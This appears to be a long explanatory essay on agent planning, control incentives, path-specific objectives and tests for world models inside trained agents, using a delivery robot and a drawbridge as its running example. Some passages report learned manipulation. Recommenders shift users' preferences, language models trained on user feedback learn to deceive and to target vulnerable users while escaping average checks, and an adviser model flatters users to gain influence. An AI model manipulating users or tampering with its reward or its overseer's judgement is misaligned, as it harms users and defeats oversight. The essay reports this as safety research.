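Contexts don't have to form a strict hierarchy. Someone cycling to the store may notice that their bicycle light has died and decide to buy batteries, which leads back to "go to the store" with a different goal. The designer has to prevent endless loops, for example by making some choices random.

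Lower contexts can also supply common sense that the top goal leaves out. "Get some groceries" normally leads to a context for shopping, not one for robbing the neighbours. But the agent's values are then partly in the rules for changing contexts, where they are harder to inspect. The definition also doesn't ensure that a lower goal is consistent with the upper one, so a context agent could also take the tunnel and miss the customer.

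In the discussion under the essay, one reader prefers a "giant soup" of models that work at different speeds and can activate each other, where contexts are clusters that form among the models. The essay's author agrees that this would be more powerful and more like human thought, but wants an artificial agent's decisions to be structured the way people understand their own goals.

### How an expected event becomes a goal

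A planner also needs a way to acquire its top-level goal. In people, this could begin with a world model that predicts events without valuing them. Suppose someone tastes a mango for the first time and enjoys it more than expected. A separate part of the brain, which predicts bodily reactions such as salivation, learns from the error in its prediction. From then on, when the person thinks of eating a mango, that part predicts those reactions.

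Thoughts that make the event seem more likely then feel rewarding, and the brain tends to drop those that make it seem less likely. A vague idea of eating a mango gives way to a far-fetched plan, then to a practical one. The same plan is less appealing to someone who feels sick, because the brain also takes the body's current state into account.

This hypothesis about the brain allows for wishful thinking. If a thought is rewarding because it raises the expected probability of success, then wrongly believing that the bridge will come down is also rewarding. The world model therefore has to keep learning from its prediction errors, whether or not the results are welcome.

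### Selection inside control

In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo distinguishes selecting a plan from controlling progress toward a goal. When the robot chooses the bridge and then steers toward it, control seems to sit inside selection. Ngo suggests that selection in turn sits inside an outermost process of control, in which people try to preserve an identity such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful". This process supplies the standards they use to select plans. They choose goals that fit the identity and may avoid evidence against it.

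One reader asks where identities come from and why people prefer some to others. The answer in the discussion is that new identities fit earlier ones, and the earliest came from what once produced rewards in the brain. An established identity can then outweigh later rewards, as when someone endures torture to remain loyal. Reward is therefore part of the explanation again, but it acts through a person's history.

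Another reader disputes the distinction. A student who chooses a career before trying it has to rely on a model and gets only one career, so the choice counts as control by Abram Demski's definition. A dancer who learned six dances, performed them all for a coach and kept the best would be closer to selection. By the same definition, choosing the bridge from a forecast is also control.

A third reader describes a hierarchy in which the wish to see one's family leads to "go to Chicago", then to "book a flight", then to individual movements. The reader adds that in real life information also flows upward, so trouble with booking might lead the person to reconsider the trip. Each level therefore has to be able to change the plans of the level above. This objection seems the most useful for designing a planner, because it doesn't depend on which process is outermost.

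### Perceptual control theory

William Powers had already described behaviour as nested control in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. In *perceptual control theory*, an organism acts to keep what it perceives close to a reference value. A simple version of one loop is

output = gain × (reference − perception)

Suppose a crosswind would push the robot 10 cm off its path, and each unit of output moves it back by 1 cm. With a gain of 9, the robot settles 1 cm from the path. It doesn't need to predict the wind or even detect it separately.

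In Powers's hierarchy, a higher loop's output sets the reference for a lower loop, while perceptions pass upward. The references correspond roughly to subgoals, and the perceptions to reports. Powers also placed a person's concept of self near the top, much as Ngo does with identity.

Error-correcting control loops are better suited to steering along a route, where the robot can correct a small error before it matters. Correcting errors isn't enough to choose the route. A robot at a raised bridge can't get closer to the far bank by driving harder, and by then it is too late to take the tunnel. It needed to compare forecasts for the two routes before it left.

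A layered agent also has to know when correction is no longer working. *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (Kahl, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) proposes a two-layer agent that estimates how much control it has from how well its predictions match what happens. The paper compares it to a skater who can handle rough ground without changing technique, but slows down or starts walking when their movements become too unreliable. The lower layer makes small corrections, and the upper layer uses the estimate of control to decide when to change strategy. In the delivery robot, the lower layer would correct for a slipping wheel, but the upper layer would have to respond to a raised bridge.

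## Stopping a planner from using control it has

Once the robot has a radio link to the bridge keeper, it can get a raised drawbridge lowered sooner. Its owner may not want it to, because each call delays boats. If the owner could set a penalty for each delayed boat, the robot could subtract it from the reward and decide whether calling was worthwhile, but often nobody can say what the penalty should be. For example, a company may want its recommender system to avoid changing readers' political views without having to say which views are right.

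*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls such variables *delicate*. A reward for a delicate variable is hard to write, and an agent that deliberately steers the variable can easily do harm. For example, there may be no acceptable ranking of political views to reward, and the law may forbid deliberately influencing a market price. The variable may even be the mechanism that computes the agent's reward, in which case an agent that altered it could also remove the penalty for doing so.

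### Control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) analyses these problems with *causal influence diagrams*, which consist of nodes joined by arrows. Each node is a decision the agent makes, a utility (a quantity it tries to maximise) or some other variable. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Any other arrow means that one node directly affects another.

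The robot's decision covers its route and whether to call. One arrow goes from this decision to the robot's position, and another from its position to delivery. The radio adds an arrow from the decision to the drawbridge. Another arrow goes from the drawbridge to the robot's position, because a raised bridge stops the robot. The radio therefore creates a path from the decision through the drawbridge to delivery.

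An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable X if it can affect X and gains by doing so. Formally, under every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision d for which

E[U, with X as it would be after d] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the total utility. On the left, only X changes as if the agent had chosen d, and everything else follows the agent's actual decision.

Suppose the bridge is up, and the robot can call once, as it sets off. If it calls and goes to the bridge, it succeeds with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82, compared with 0.64 if it goes there without calling and 0.75 if it takes the tunnel. An unrestricted planner therefore calls. If the bridge then moved as though the robot hadn't called, the robot's chance of success would fall from 0.82 to 0.64, so the robot has a control incentive over the bridge.

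Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path leads from the decision through X to a utility. Without a path from the decision to X, the decision cannot affect X, and without a path from X to a utility, changing X does not affect the utility.

| Variable | Can the decision affect it? | Does it affect delivery? | Control incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawbridge, no radio | No | Yes | No |
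| Drawbridge, with radio | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Screen, with a remote control | Yes | No | No |

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives an earlier definition that would count the first row as an incentive too, because the robot would benefit from moving the bridge if it could. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that, under that definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

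A path in the diagram shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. If calling raised the bridge's chance of coming down only from 0.4 to 0.41, the diagram would be the same, but the robot would take the tunnel and have no reason to call. The incentive also describes what an optimal agent could gain, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes from intention, which concerns the agent's actual reasons for choosing its policy.

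A recommender system's choice of posts affects the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the system has an incentive to influence those opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. A reader gives an example in the discussion under Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). The system suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. The user clicks a cat post half the time and a first panda post only 40% of the time, but after reading one panda post they click every later one.

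| Posts | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A system that maximises real clicks shows pandas, while the redesigned one shows cats.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues extend this idea to tasks with many steps. They divide the state into a delicate part z and the rest, choose a default action, and score each possible action a as follows:

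score of a = E[U after a, with z moving as it would after the default]

This *path-specific objective* counts all the effects of an action except those that pass through z. Farquhar and colleagues prove that maximising it is equivalent to maximising utility in a diagram without the arrows by which the agent influences z. No path in that diagram runs from the decision through z, so the agent has no control incentive over z.

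For the robot, z is the drawbridge and the default is not to call. When the bridge is up, the plans compare like this:

| Plan | Real chance of success | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, with a call | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Bridge, without a call | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Tunnel | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The robot takes the tunnel, so the restraint lowers its chance of delivering the parcel by 0.07. A call as it sets off has no effect when the bridge is already down, so over all trips the restraint means about 23 fewer parcels delivered per thousand.

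The owner could get the same result by removing the radio. But sometimes the same action is both useful and harmful. Suppose there is no radio, but the keeper lowers a raised bridge with probability 0.7 when a robot is waiting beside it. The bridge route actually succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82. The owner has no radio call to forbid, and forbidding the whole route would stop the robot from using a bridge that was already down. A path-specific objective still scores the route at 0.64 when the bridge starts raised.

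A planner that is stopped from controlling something can still respond to it. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent that scores its plans as if the person stayed put takes the long path, but it will use the short one if the person is already in the water.

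When the agent took a random action 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting a penalty of 11 for each push.

The designer also has to specify how z would move after the default. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways:

- A *policy baseline* simulates what would happen to z if the agent followed a trusted policy.
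- A *state baseline* uses a rule for how z usually changes.
- A *fixed baseline* holds z at its present value.

The fixed baseline is the simplest, but it doesn't suit something that moves by itself. It would treat a lowered bridge as certain to stay down and score the bridge route at 1 instead of 0.88.

### Learners that change their own inputs

A safe objective may not be enough if the training procedure rewards something else. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners whose behaviour changes the data they later receive. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting its readers better or by making them more predictable. Such shifts can also be good, as when an effective collision alarm makes collisions rarer.

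In one test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent plays repeatedly against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the present round and raises it by 1 in the next. They trained agents to maximise only the present reward, so the agents should have defected, and with ordinary training they did. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so selection favoured them. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward function was the same.

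Without selection, agents trained by Q-learning still cooperated in 80 to 90% of rounds in three of five runs. When an agent that usually repeats its last choice cooperates, it has usually just cooperated in the previous round too, so it credits the present choice with the benefit of the previous one. It confuses a correlation with an effect, as does an agent that mistakes its own action for evidence.

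Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets the later benefit of its actions. This brought cooperation close to its normal level in most settings, but up to 20% cooperation remained when populations of 10 went through selection at every step.

They also simulated a news service in which readers became more interested in any topic they saw, and returned more often if they liked what it showed them. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Context swapping didn't work well here. The researchers built the shifts into the simulation, so the results show that a training method can amplify them, but not how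 much real readers change.

MONA, a training method from 2025, also tries to stop an agent from planning for later rewards. It trains the agent on each action's immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of that action. *MONA* (2025) proves that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can have control incentives over all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent can have them only over the current step. That step includes the approval, so the agent could still gain by influencing the overseer's judgement. Krueger and colleagues' results also suggest that designers need to check whether any outer selection process rewards long-term effects.

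*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyses how an adviser's patience affects its incentive to gain influence. In the model, the adviser can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that flatters the user and makes them more dependent. On a scale that approaches 1 for an agent acting directly, the adviser's long-run influence is 1/3 with a discount factor of 0.6, 8/9 with 0.9 and about 0.99 with 0.99. Ending the relationship soon enough removes the incentive to gain influence, but it doesn't limit how much influence the adviser has.

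### Recommenders that shift preferences

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. They treated readers' preferences as delicate but let the recommender build loyalty through good service. They ran the experiment 100 times with 10 types of reader and 10 types of article. All three baselines reduced preference drift by similar amounts, without meaningful harm to accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some, because readers always became more interested in what they saw.

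Another approach is to penalise the change itself. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues want designers to predict *induced preference shifts*, the changes a recommender causes in users' preferences, before deploying the recommender. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each to infer users' preferences and predict how these would change under a new recommender.

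They then judged each recommendation by how well it suited the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The penalised recommenders maximised the sum of the three scores, while the others maximised only the first. In this test, Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders directly on simulated users and knew exactly how their preferences changed:

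| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender achieved the most engagement by moving users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%. The penalised recommender's higher sum is partly to be expected, because it was trained to maximise that sum.

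In practice, designers would have to rely on the learned model of users. A penalised long-term recommender trained on that model still achieved a sum of 15.52 with the simulated users. The model's estimate for the unpenalised recommender was too high, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but its estimates put the two recommenders in the correct order. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would gain by shifting users' preferences, which may not be true of every real service.

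Language models can learn similar behaviour. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to get good feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to target them and behave appropriately with everyone else, so a check on average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

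Evidence from real platforms is harder to interpret. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on a temporary content-moderation campaign. The campaign changed users' behaviour, the recommender learned from that behaviour, and the changes in engagement persisted after the campaign ended. So a recommender can make a temporary change last, but the experiment doesn't show that the recommender benefited from changing users' preferences or selected content for that purpose.

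Users may also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who adjust how much recommended content they consume. When they do, recommendations can eventually stop directly affecting their opinions. Simulations in which users passively absorb whatever they see may therefore overstate the drift.

### The choice of baseline

The usefulness of a path-specific score depends on its default. Suppose staff called the keeper on every earlier trip, and the designers use that routine as the default. The bridge route then scores 0.82 whether or not the robot calls, so the robot has no reason to call. It goes to the bridge, nobody calls the keeper, and it gets across only 64% of the time. Because the default can differ from what actually happens, designers shouldn't use path-specific scores as forecasts, for example to decide whether to send a duplicate parcel.

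It isn't clear what a correct baseline for human preferences would be. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) criticises the baselines of both Farquhar and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues for ignoring people's preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone who wants to learn to enjoy jazz might welcome a shift that random recommendations would never produce. The paper argues that a recommender can't tell welcome shifts from unwelcome ones without learning which preferences users want to have.

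Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and will penalise some harmless recommenders, because they prefer to err on the side of caution. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) suggests that this trade-off may be hard to avoid. It compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences an AI system can change, and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

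### Harm without an incentive

An agent can also damage something it has no incentive to influence. Suppose a call to the keeper alerts the tunnel staff too, and they raise the chance of a clear tunnel from 0.75 to 0.85. A path-specific robot would call in order to use the tunnel. The call could also lower the bridge and hold up the boats, even though the robot gets no credit for lowering the bridge.

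Farquhar and colleagues therefore require a delicate variable to be *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Political views might be fairly stable, since people are already exposed to many competing influences, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove stability.

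Armstrong and Gorman argue that an agent may behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. In their example, a mobile game chooses a new player's opponent. Losing to someone with a flashy, expensive sword makes the player overrate the sword. The designers can score each match as if the player's opinion hadn't changed, but the match also affects what the player knows about the game. If this knowledge is correlated with the opinion and encourages the same purchase, choosing the opponent with the sword can still get the highest score.

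In the discussion, a researcher who helped develop control incentives agrees that removing the incentive doesn't rule out influence. They added "instrumental" to the name to distinguish control as a means from control as a side effect. Another reader suggests treating the player's knowledge as delicate too, but notes that choosing opponents at random would achieve the same thing more simply. The delicate label would also work for the tunnel, but each thing treated as delicate leaves the agent with fewer ways to do its job.

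A penalty on the change itself also covers accidental changes, but it can give the agent a reason to keep the variable from changing. Suppose an ambulance crew has the bridge lowered. A robot that loses points whenever the bridge departs from its usual movements would have a reason to get it raised again, while a path-specific robot would cross. Krueger and colleagues make the same distinction for human preferences, which people should remain free to change in response to good arguments.

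### Missing arrows

The designers also need a correct causal diagram. Suppose they don't know that the keeper watches for waiting robots. In their log, the bridge comes down 70% of the time if it is still up when the robot arrives, and they attribute this to boat traffic. They then score the bridge route at 0.82, so the robot goes to the bridge and holds up the boats, even though they removed every arrow they knew about.

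Everitt and colleagues reply that designers often know the causal relationships because these follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. This helps more when the delicate variable is a reward mechanism than when it is a keeper's habits or a reader's opinions. Farquhar and colleagues note that even with the right diagram, experiments alone generally can't determine path-specific effects over more than one step. A designer would have to know, for a trip when the robot called the bridge, what the bridge would have done if the robot hadn't called. A simulator can replay that trip with and without the call, but the answer then depends on the simulator's assumptions.

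The earlier test for control could at least reveal the missing arrow, provided the log includes trips when the bridge was up and the robot stayed away.

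## Testing whether an agent plans this way

A tester who knows nothing about how a trained delivery robot was designed can learn a good deal about what it expects the drawbridge to do by watching which route it chooses. The tester can do this before looking inside the network.

### Switching points

Suppose the robot reads the tunnel's chance of being clear from a sign at the start. The tester changes the figure on the sign and records which route the robot takes. A robot that models the drawbridge correctly switches from the bridge to the tunnel once the figure passes 0.88 with the bridge down, or 0.64 with it up. A robot that ignores the bridge's position switches at the same figure either way.

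If the robot always makes the same choice in the same situation, seven trials are enough to find a switching point to within 0.01, because each trial halves the remaining range. If its choices vary, the tester looks for the figure at which it takes each route half the time.

Different faults produce different pairs of switching points:

| How the robot plans | Switches at, bridge down | Switches at, bridge up |
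|---|---|---|
| Uses the bridge's position and the true probabilities | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Knows only the bridge route's overall success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Counts only on crossing as soon as it arrives | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Treats the bridge's position at each step as independent | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Assumes the bridge will stay as it is | 1 | 0 |
| Assumes the bridge will be down when needed | 1 | 1 |

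The tester can also work backwards from the robot's choices between the two routes to its one-step expectations. Let d be the robot's probability that a lowered bridge stays down for a step, and r its probability that a raised one comes down. From a raised start, the bridge route fails only if the bridge stays up twice, so 0.64 = 1 − (1 − r)², which gives r = 0.4. From a lowered start, 0.88 = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − r), which gives d = 0.8.

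This calculation assumes that the robot plans correctly. A robot with switching points of 0.80 and 0.40 could have the right expectations but overlook the chance to wait. It could also plan correctly but have the wrong expectations, d = 0.74 and r = 0.23. To distinguish these two explanations, the tester can shorten the deadline to two steps, which leaves no time to wait, and offer an alternative route that takes two steps. A robot that overlooks waiting still switches at 0.80 and 0.40, while one with the wrong expectations now switches at 0.74 and 0.23.

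The tester also has to know the goal. If being stranded at the bridge carries a penalty of 2, a robot with correct expectations switches at 0.64 when the bridge is down. A tester who assumed all failures were equally bad would wrongly conclude that the robot was too pessimistic about the bridge.

The same method can test restraint. With a working radio and a raised bridge, a robot that is free to call the keeper switches at 0.82, compared with 0.64 for a robot that scores its plans as if it had not called.

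### What competence implies about the world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this idea in *General agents contain world models*, which first appeared as *General agents need world models*. They show that anyone who can give a sufficiently competent agent enough different goals can recover the transition probabilities of its environment from the agent's choices.

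The environment is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change, the agent can see the whole state, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually reach the bridge, then be across at the next step", or a choice between several sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*. The agent's policy is deterministic, and for every goal up to depth n it must satisfy

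P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy succeeds)

Here δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best policy. With δ = 0.5, for example, the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best policy does.

To recover one probability, the tester gives the agent a goal that it can reach in either of two ways. Suppose the tester wants to know how likely a lowered bridge is to stay down while the robot waits beside it. The robot will make ten such waits, each starting with the bridge down. It can reach its goal by

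- turning left first, and then having the bridge stay down on at most k of the ten waits, or
- turning right first, and then having it stay down on more than k.

The robot can't affect the bridge, so its first turn is in effect a bet on whether the bridge will stay down on more than k of 10 waits. The tester repeats the question with larger values of k until the robot turns left. If the true probability is 0.8, the bridge stays down on more than 7 waits with probability 0.68, but on more than 8 with probability only 0.38. A perfect robot therefore first turns left at k = 8, which gives the estimate 8/10 = 0.8. A robot with δ = 0.5 might not turn left until k = 9, which gives 0.9.

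The error of an estimate made this way is at most

|estimated P − true P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Ten waits make a goal of depth 21, because each wait needs two subgoals and the first turn needs one. For P = 0.8, the error bound for a perfect agent is 0.13 at depth 21 and 0.04 at depth 201. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy also has a bound of 0.13 at depth 201, so an agent that often fails at long tasks can still reveal a fairly accurate model. Rare events are an exception. If an event has a probability of 0.01, even a perfect agent at depth 201 has a bound of about 0.01, so it could treat the event as nearly impossible.

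The experiments used a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Richens and colleagues trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on the fewest steps and 0.034 for those trained on the most. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents, but the average error still shrank at about the predicted rate as agents learned to handle deeper goals. However, these agents planned with explicit world models, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there. This is easier than finding one in an agent trained without an explicit model.

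The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. If the goal is for the bridge to be down at the next step and the robot has no radio, every action is equally good, so we can't infer the robot's expectations from its choice. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals puts no limit on any transition probability. Deeper goals reveal expectations about things the agent can't control because they link those things to an action it can choose.

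The argument requires the agent to be competent. Older *representation theorems* show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if they had beliefs and a utility function. But a tester may be able to fit beliefs to an agent that acts at random, and those beliefs would reveal nothing about what the agent had learned. The *good regulator theorem* of 1970 does not prove that a good controller must contain a model, though many people cite it for that. As Richens and colleagues point out, its "model" is just a deterministic policy, which could take the same action in every state.

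Richens and colleagues' procedure recovers the true probabilities because it assumes the agent does well in the real environment. A tester looking for the agent's mistakes needs the agent's own expectations, as in the switching-point test. They show that the same procedure recovers these expectations if the agent instead does well by the standards of its own world model, though this version assumes that the agent has one.

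### Random choices and hidden states

Two papers from 2026 weaken the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided the failure rate δ is below 1/2. The method can't work at higher rates because an agent that tossed a coin for every bet would succeed at least half as often as the best policy, yet its choices would reveal nothing.

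Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. For example, a robot could bet either that the bridge will stay down on each of the next r waits or that it will rise on the first. If the true probability of staying down is 0.8, the second bet has a 0.2 chance of winning. A perfect robot therefore chooses the first bet for r = 7, when its chance is 0.21, but not for r = 8, when its chance is 0.17. These two choices place the probability between 0.797 and 0.812. With these goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, although this result requires a deterministic agent.

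The theorem also holds when the agent can't see the whole state, a result Cifuentes calls somewhat counterintuitive. The goals refer to the true state, so a robot with a covered camera could reach its goal without knowing it. After placing its bet, the robot can do no better than move at random until the required events have happened. If the goals referred only to what the robot observed, it might need no knowledge of the underlying world. The result could also be false if the robot were penalized for taking too long, as it might be if it had a deadline.

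Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires the agent to do well only on average and asks what it has to remember. For a bet with two possible outcomes, the relative loss is

loss = probability of the wrong choice × (difference in success rates / higher success rate)

If the bridge is down with probability 0.8, betting that it is up loses 0.6/0.8 = 75% of the best possible chance of success. A robot with an average loss of 15% on this bet must choose correctly 80% of the time. Testers would learn almost nothing from a bet at 0.51 against 0.49, because even a robot that always chose wrongly would lose only 4%. They should therefore use bets in which one outcome is much more likely than the other.

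Suppose the camera fails one step after the robot saw the bridge, and the robot has to bet on whether the bridge is down now. It should bet that the bridge is still where it saw it, because a lowered bridge stays down with probability 0.8 and a raised one stays up with probability 0.6. If the robot's memory were the same in both cases, it would have to bet the same way in both, and its average loss would be at least one sixth if the cases were equally common. A lower average loss would show that its memory distinguished them.

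Nayebi's results apply only to distinctions that the tasks test. If no task depends on the screen, the robot can perform well without remembering what it showed. Even perfect performance leaves some questions about cause and effect open. Suppose the robot calls the keeper and a raised bridge comes down. If the chance of this is 0.7 with a call and 0.4 without one, the probability that the bridge would have come down anyway could be anywhere from 14% to 57%. A path-specific objective can depend on such facts when a plan has several steps, so a tester can't assume that a competent robot knows them.

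### The agent-like structure problem

A tester who has recovered accurate probabilities from a robot's choices still doesn't know how the robot makes those choices. It might look up the right route in a table with an entry for each combination of bridge position and figure on the sign. With figures from 0.00 to 1.00, 202 entries would be enough to reproduce both switching points exactly. Richens and colleagues make the same distinction. They prove that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan.

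In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth asks when an agent must contain a separate world model. He hopes to prove, roughly, that a system which reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. The search process takes in a goal and returns a plan, while the world model takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. Apart from these inputs and outputs, each should be largely isolated from the rest of the system.

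Wentworth gives no credit for proofs that an agent merely behaves as if it had these parts, and he rules out solutions in which the environment has no hidden state. The original theorem of Richens and colleagues has both limitations. The extensions still don't meet his criteria, because they constrain what an agent's choices or memory must distinguish, not how the agent divides the work among its parts.

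A reader argues in the discussion that an agent does not need to separate modelling from planning. It could repeatedly sample many possible world models and adjust its plan slightly for each, giving more weight to models that fit the evidence. It would eventually reach the same plan as an agent with a separate model, but its memory would never contain a single model representing its overall beliefs. This would generally take more computation, and the reader suggests that the most efficient version might have to separate the two.

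The same reader supports this suggestion with an example. A computer builds simple robots every day and copies the ones that collected the most of some resource. Neither the robots nor the computer has an obvious world model. To speed up progress, the computer could learn to predict how well a design would do, then search for the design with the best prediction. The improved system has a clear model and search process.

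Testers can make it less plausible that the robot relies on a memorised table by using situations it can't have memorised. They could change the bridge's timetable, give the robot time to observe the new movements, and then find its switching points without letting it make any deliveries. If the switching points move at once to the new correct values, the robot is probably combining a forecast with a goal. Testers have to look inside the robot to find where the forecast is.

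### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small model that learns to read a variable from a network's internal activity. To build one for the drawbridge, the tester records the activity in many situations, labels each with the bridge's position, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the activity. For a probe of planned moves, the labels are what the robot did later, such as whether it waited at the bridge.

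An accurate probe doesn't show that the robot uses the variable. In a network that processes camera images, information about the advertisement may pass through many layers without affecting the route. If the activity contains the bridge's position and the figure on the sign, a flexible probe can also calculate the best route from them, even if the robot never does. Richens and colleagues note that training a probe with labels can make it unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or both.

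A robot that follows the right-hand wall has no plan, but its next ten moves may still be predictable from its position. A probe for planned moves could therefore appear to have found a plan when it has only read the robot's position.

The tester can answer these objections by changing the activity and observing the effect. Suppose the bridge is down, and the tester overwrites the robot's internal record to represent a raised bridge without changing the camera image. If the switching point moves from 0.88 to 0.64, the robot uses that record to choose its route. A change in route alone wouldn't be enough, because damage to the network could also cause one. As a control, the tester should make random changes of the same size to the activity, which shouldn't produce the same shift.

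The tester can replace the robot's planned move, "wait at the bridge, then cross", with "take the tunnel" before the robot sets off. This kind of intervention worked in the 2025 study of a Sokoban-playing agent, which is much stronger evidence of planning than a probe alone. That agent also benefited from extra time to compute, which a stored table of moves wouldn't explain.

Richens and colleagues object that such studies risk circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to respond consistently to changes in its model is close to assuming that it has a causal model. This criticism is fair for a proof that assumes consistency, but weaker for an experiment, in which the agent might not have responded consistently.

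Probes can also find knowledge that the behavioural procedure misses. A robot that predicts the bridge well but plans badly may act as if it knows little, even though its internal activity contains an accurate forecast.

### Looking for a separate code for controllable things

CF-JEPA's designers built in separate controllable and uncontrollable parts. To find out whether another network has learned a similar division, a tester could start it from the same situation many times and vary only the action. If it has, its internal predictions of the robot's position should change with the action, while its predictions of the drawbridge and screen should not.

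The network may use different codes for the robot and the bridge because they look different, so separate codes don't prove that it represents control. A better test would use two identical carts, one that obeys the robot's commands and one that moves by itself, and swap their roles between trips. If the network represents control, a probe trained to identify the controlled cart should keep working after each swap. If the tester then overwrites the network's encoding of which cart is controlled, the robot should start planning with the wrong cart.

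The radio provides a similar test. Once the robot has had a chance to learn what calling does, its prediction for a raised bridge should depend on whether it calls. A network that has only learned to label bridges as uncontrollable would predict the same thing whether or not the robot calls.

Nayebi proves that tasks that split into separate blocks favour internal states that divide information in a corresponding way. This makes some separation plausible in robots that face such tasks, but doesn't imply that the separated information is stored in different neurons. Under further assumptions, two nearly perfect agents must make the same distinctions relevant to their decisions, but they may encode them differently. A probe trained on one robot may therefore fail on another that makes the same distinctions.

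### From symptoms to likely faults

The same symptom can have several causes, so each row below pairs the most likely fault with a test that could confirm it.

| Symptom | Likely fault | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Switching point is the same with the bridge up or down | The encoder dropped the bridge, or the planner ignores it | Probe for the bridge's position; if the probe finds it, suspect the planner |
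| Switching point changes with the advertisement | A distractor has entered the latent state or the goal | Change only the screen, as distractor benchmarks do |
| Robot takes the bridge even when the tunnel is almost certain to be clear | The planner assumes success when it predicts | Request an outcome and compare how often it happens with the prediction |
| Forecasts are accurate for one step but poor for ten | Errors accumulate in the rollout | Check calibration separately at each horizon |
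| Longer searches predict better results but deliver fewer parcels | The search exploits errors in the model | Try the plan from each round of search in a simulator |
| Robot never calls the keeper, although calling would help | Its log contains no calls, or its test for control missed their effect | Make some calls at random |
| Robot gets stuck at a place that looks close to the goal | Latent distance doesn't match the route | Compare latent distances with the lengths of real paths |
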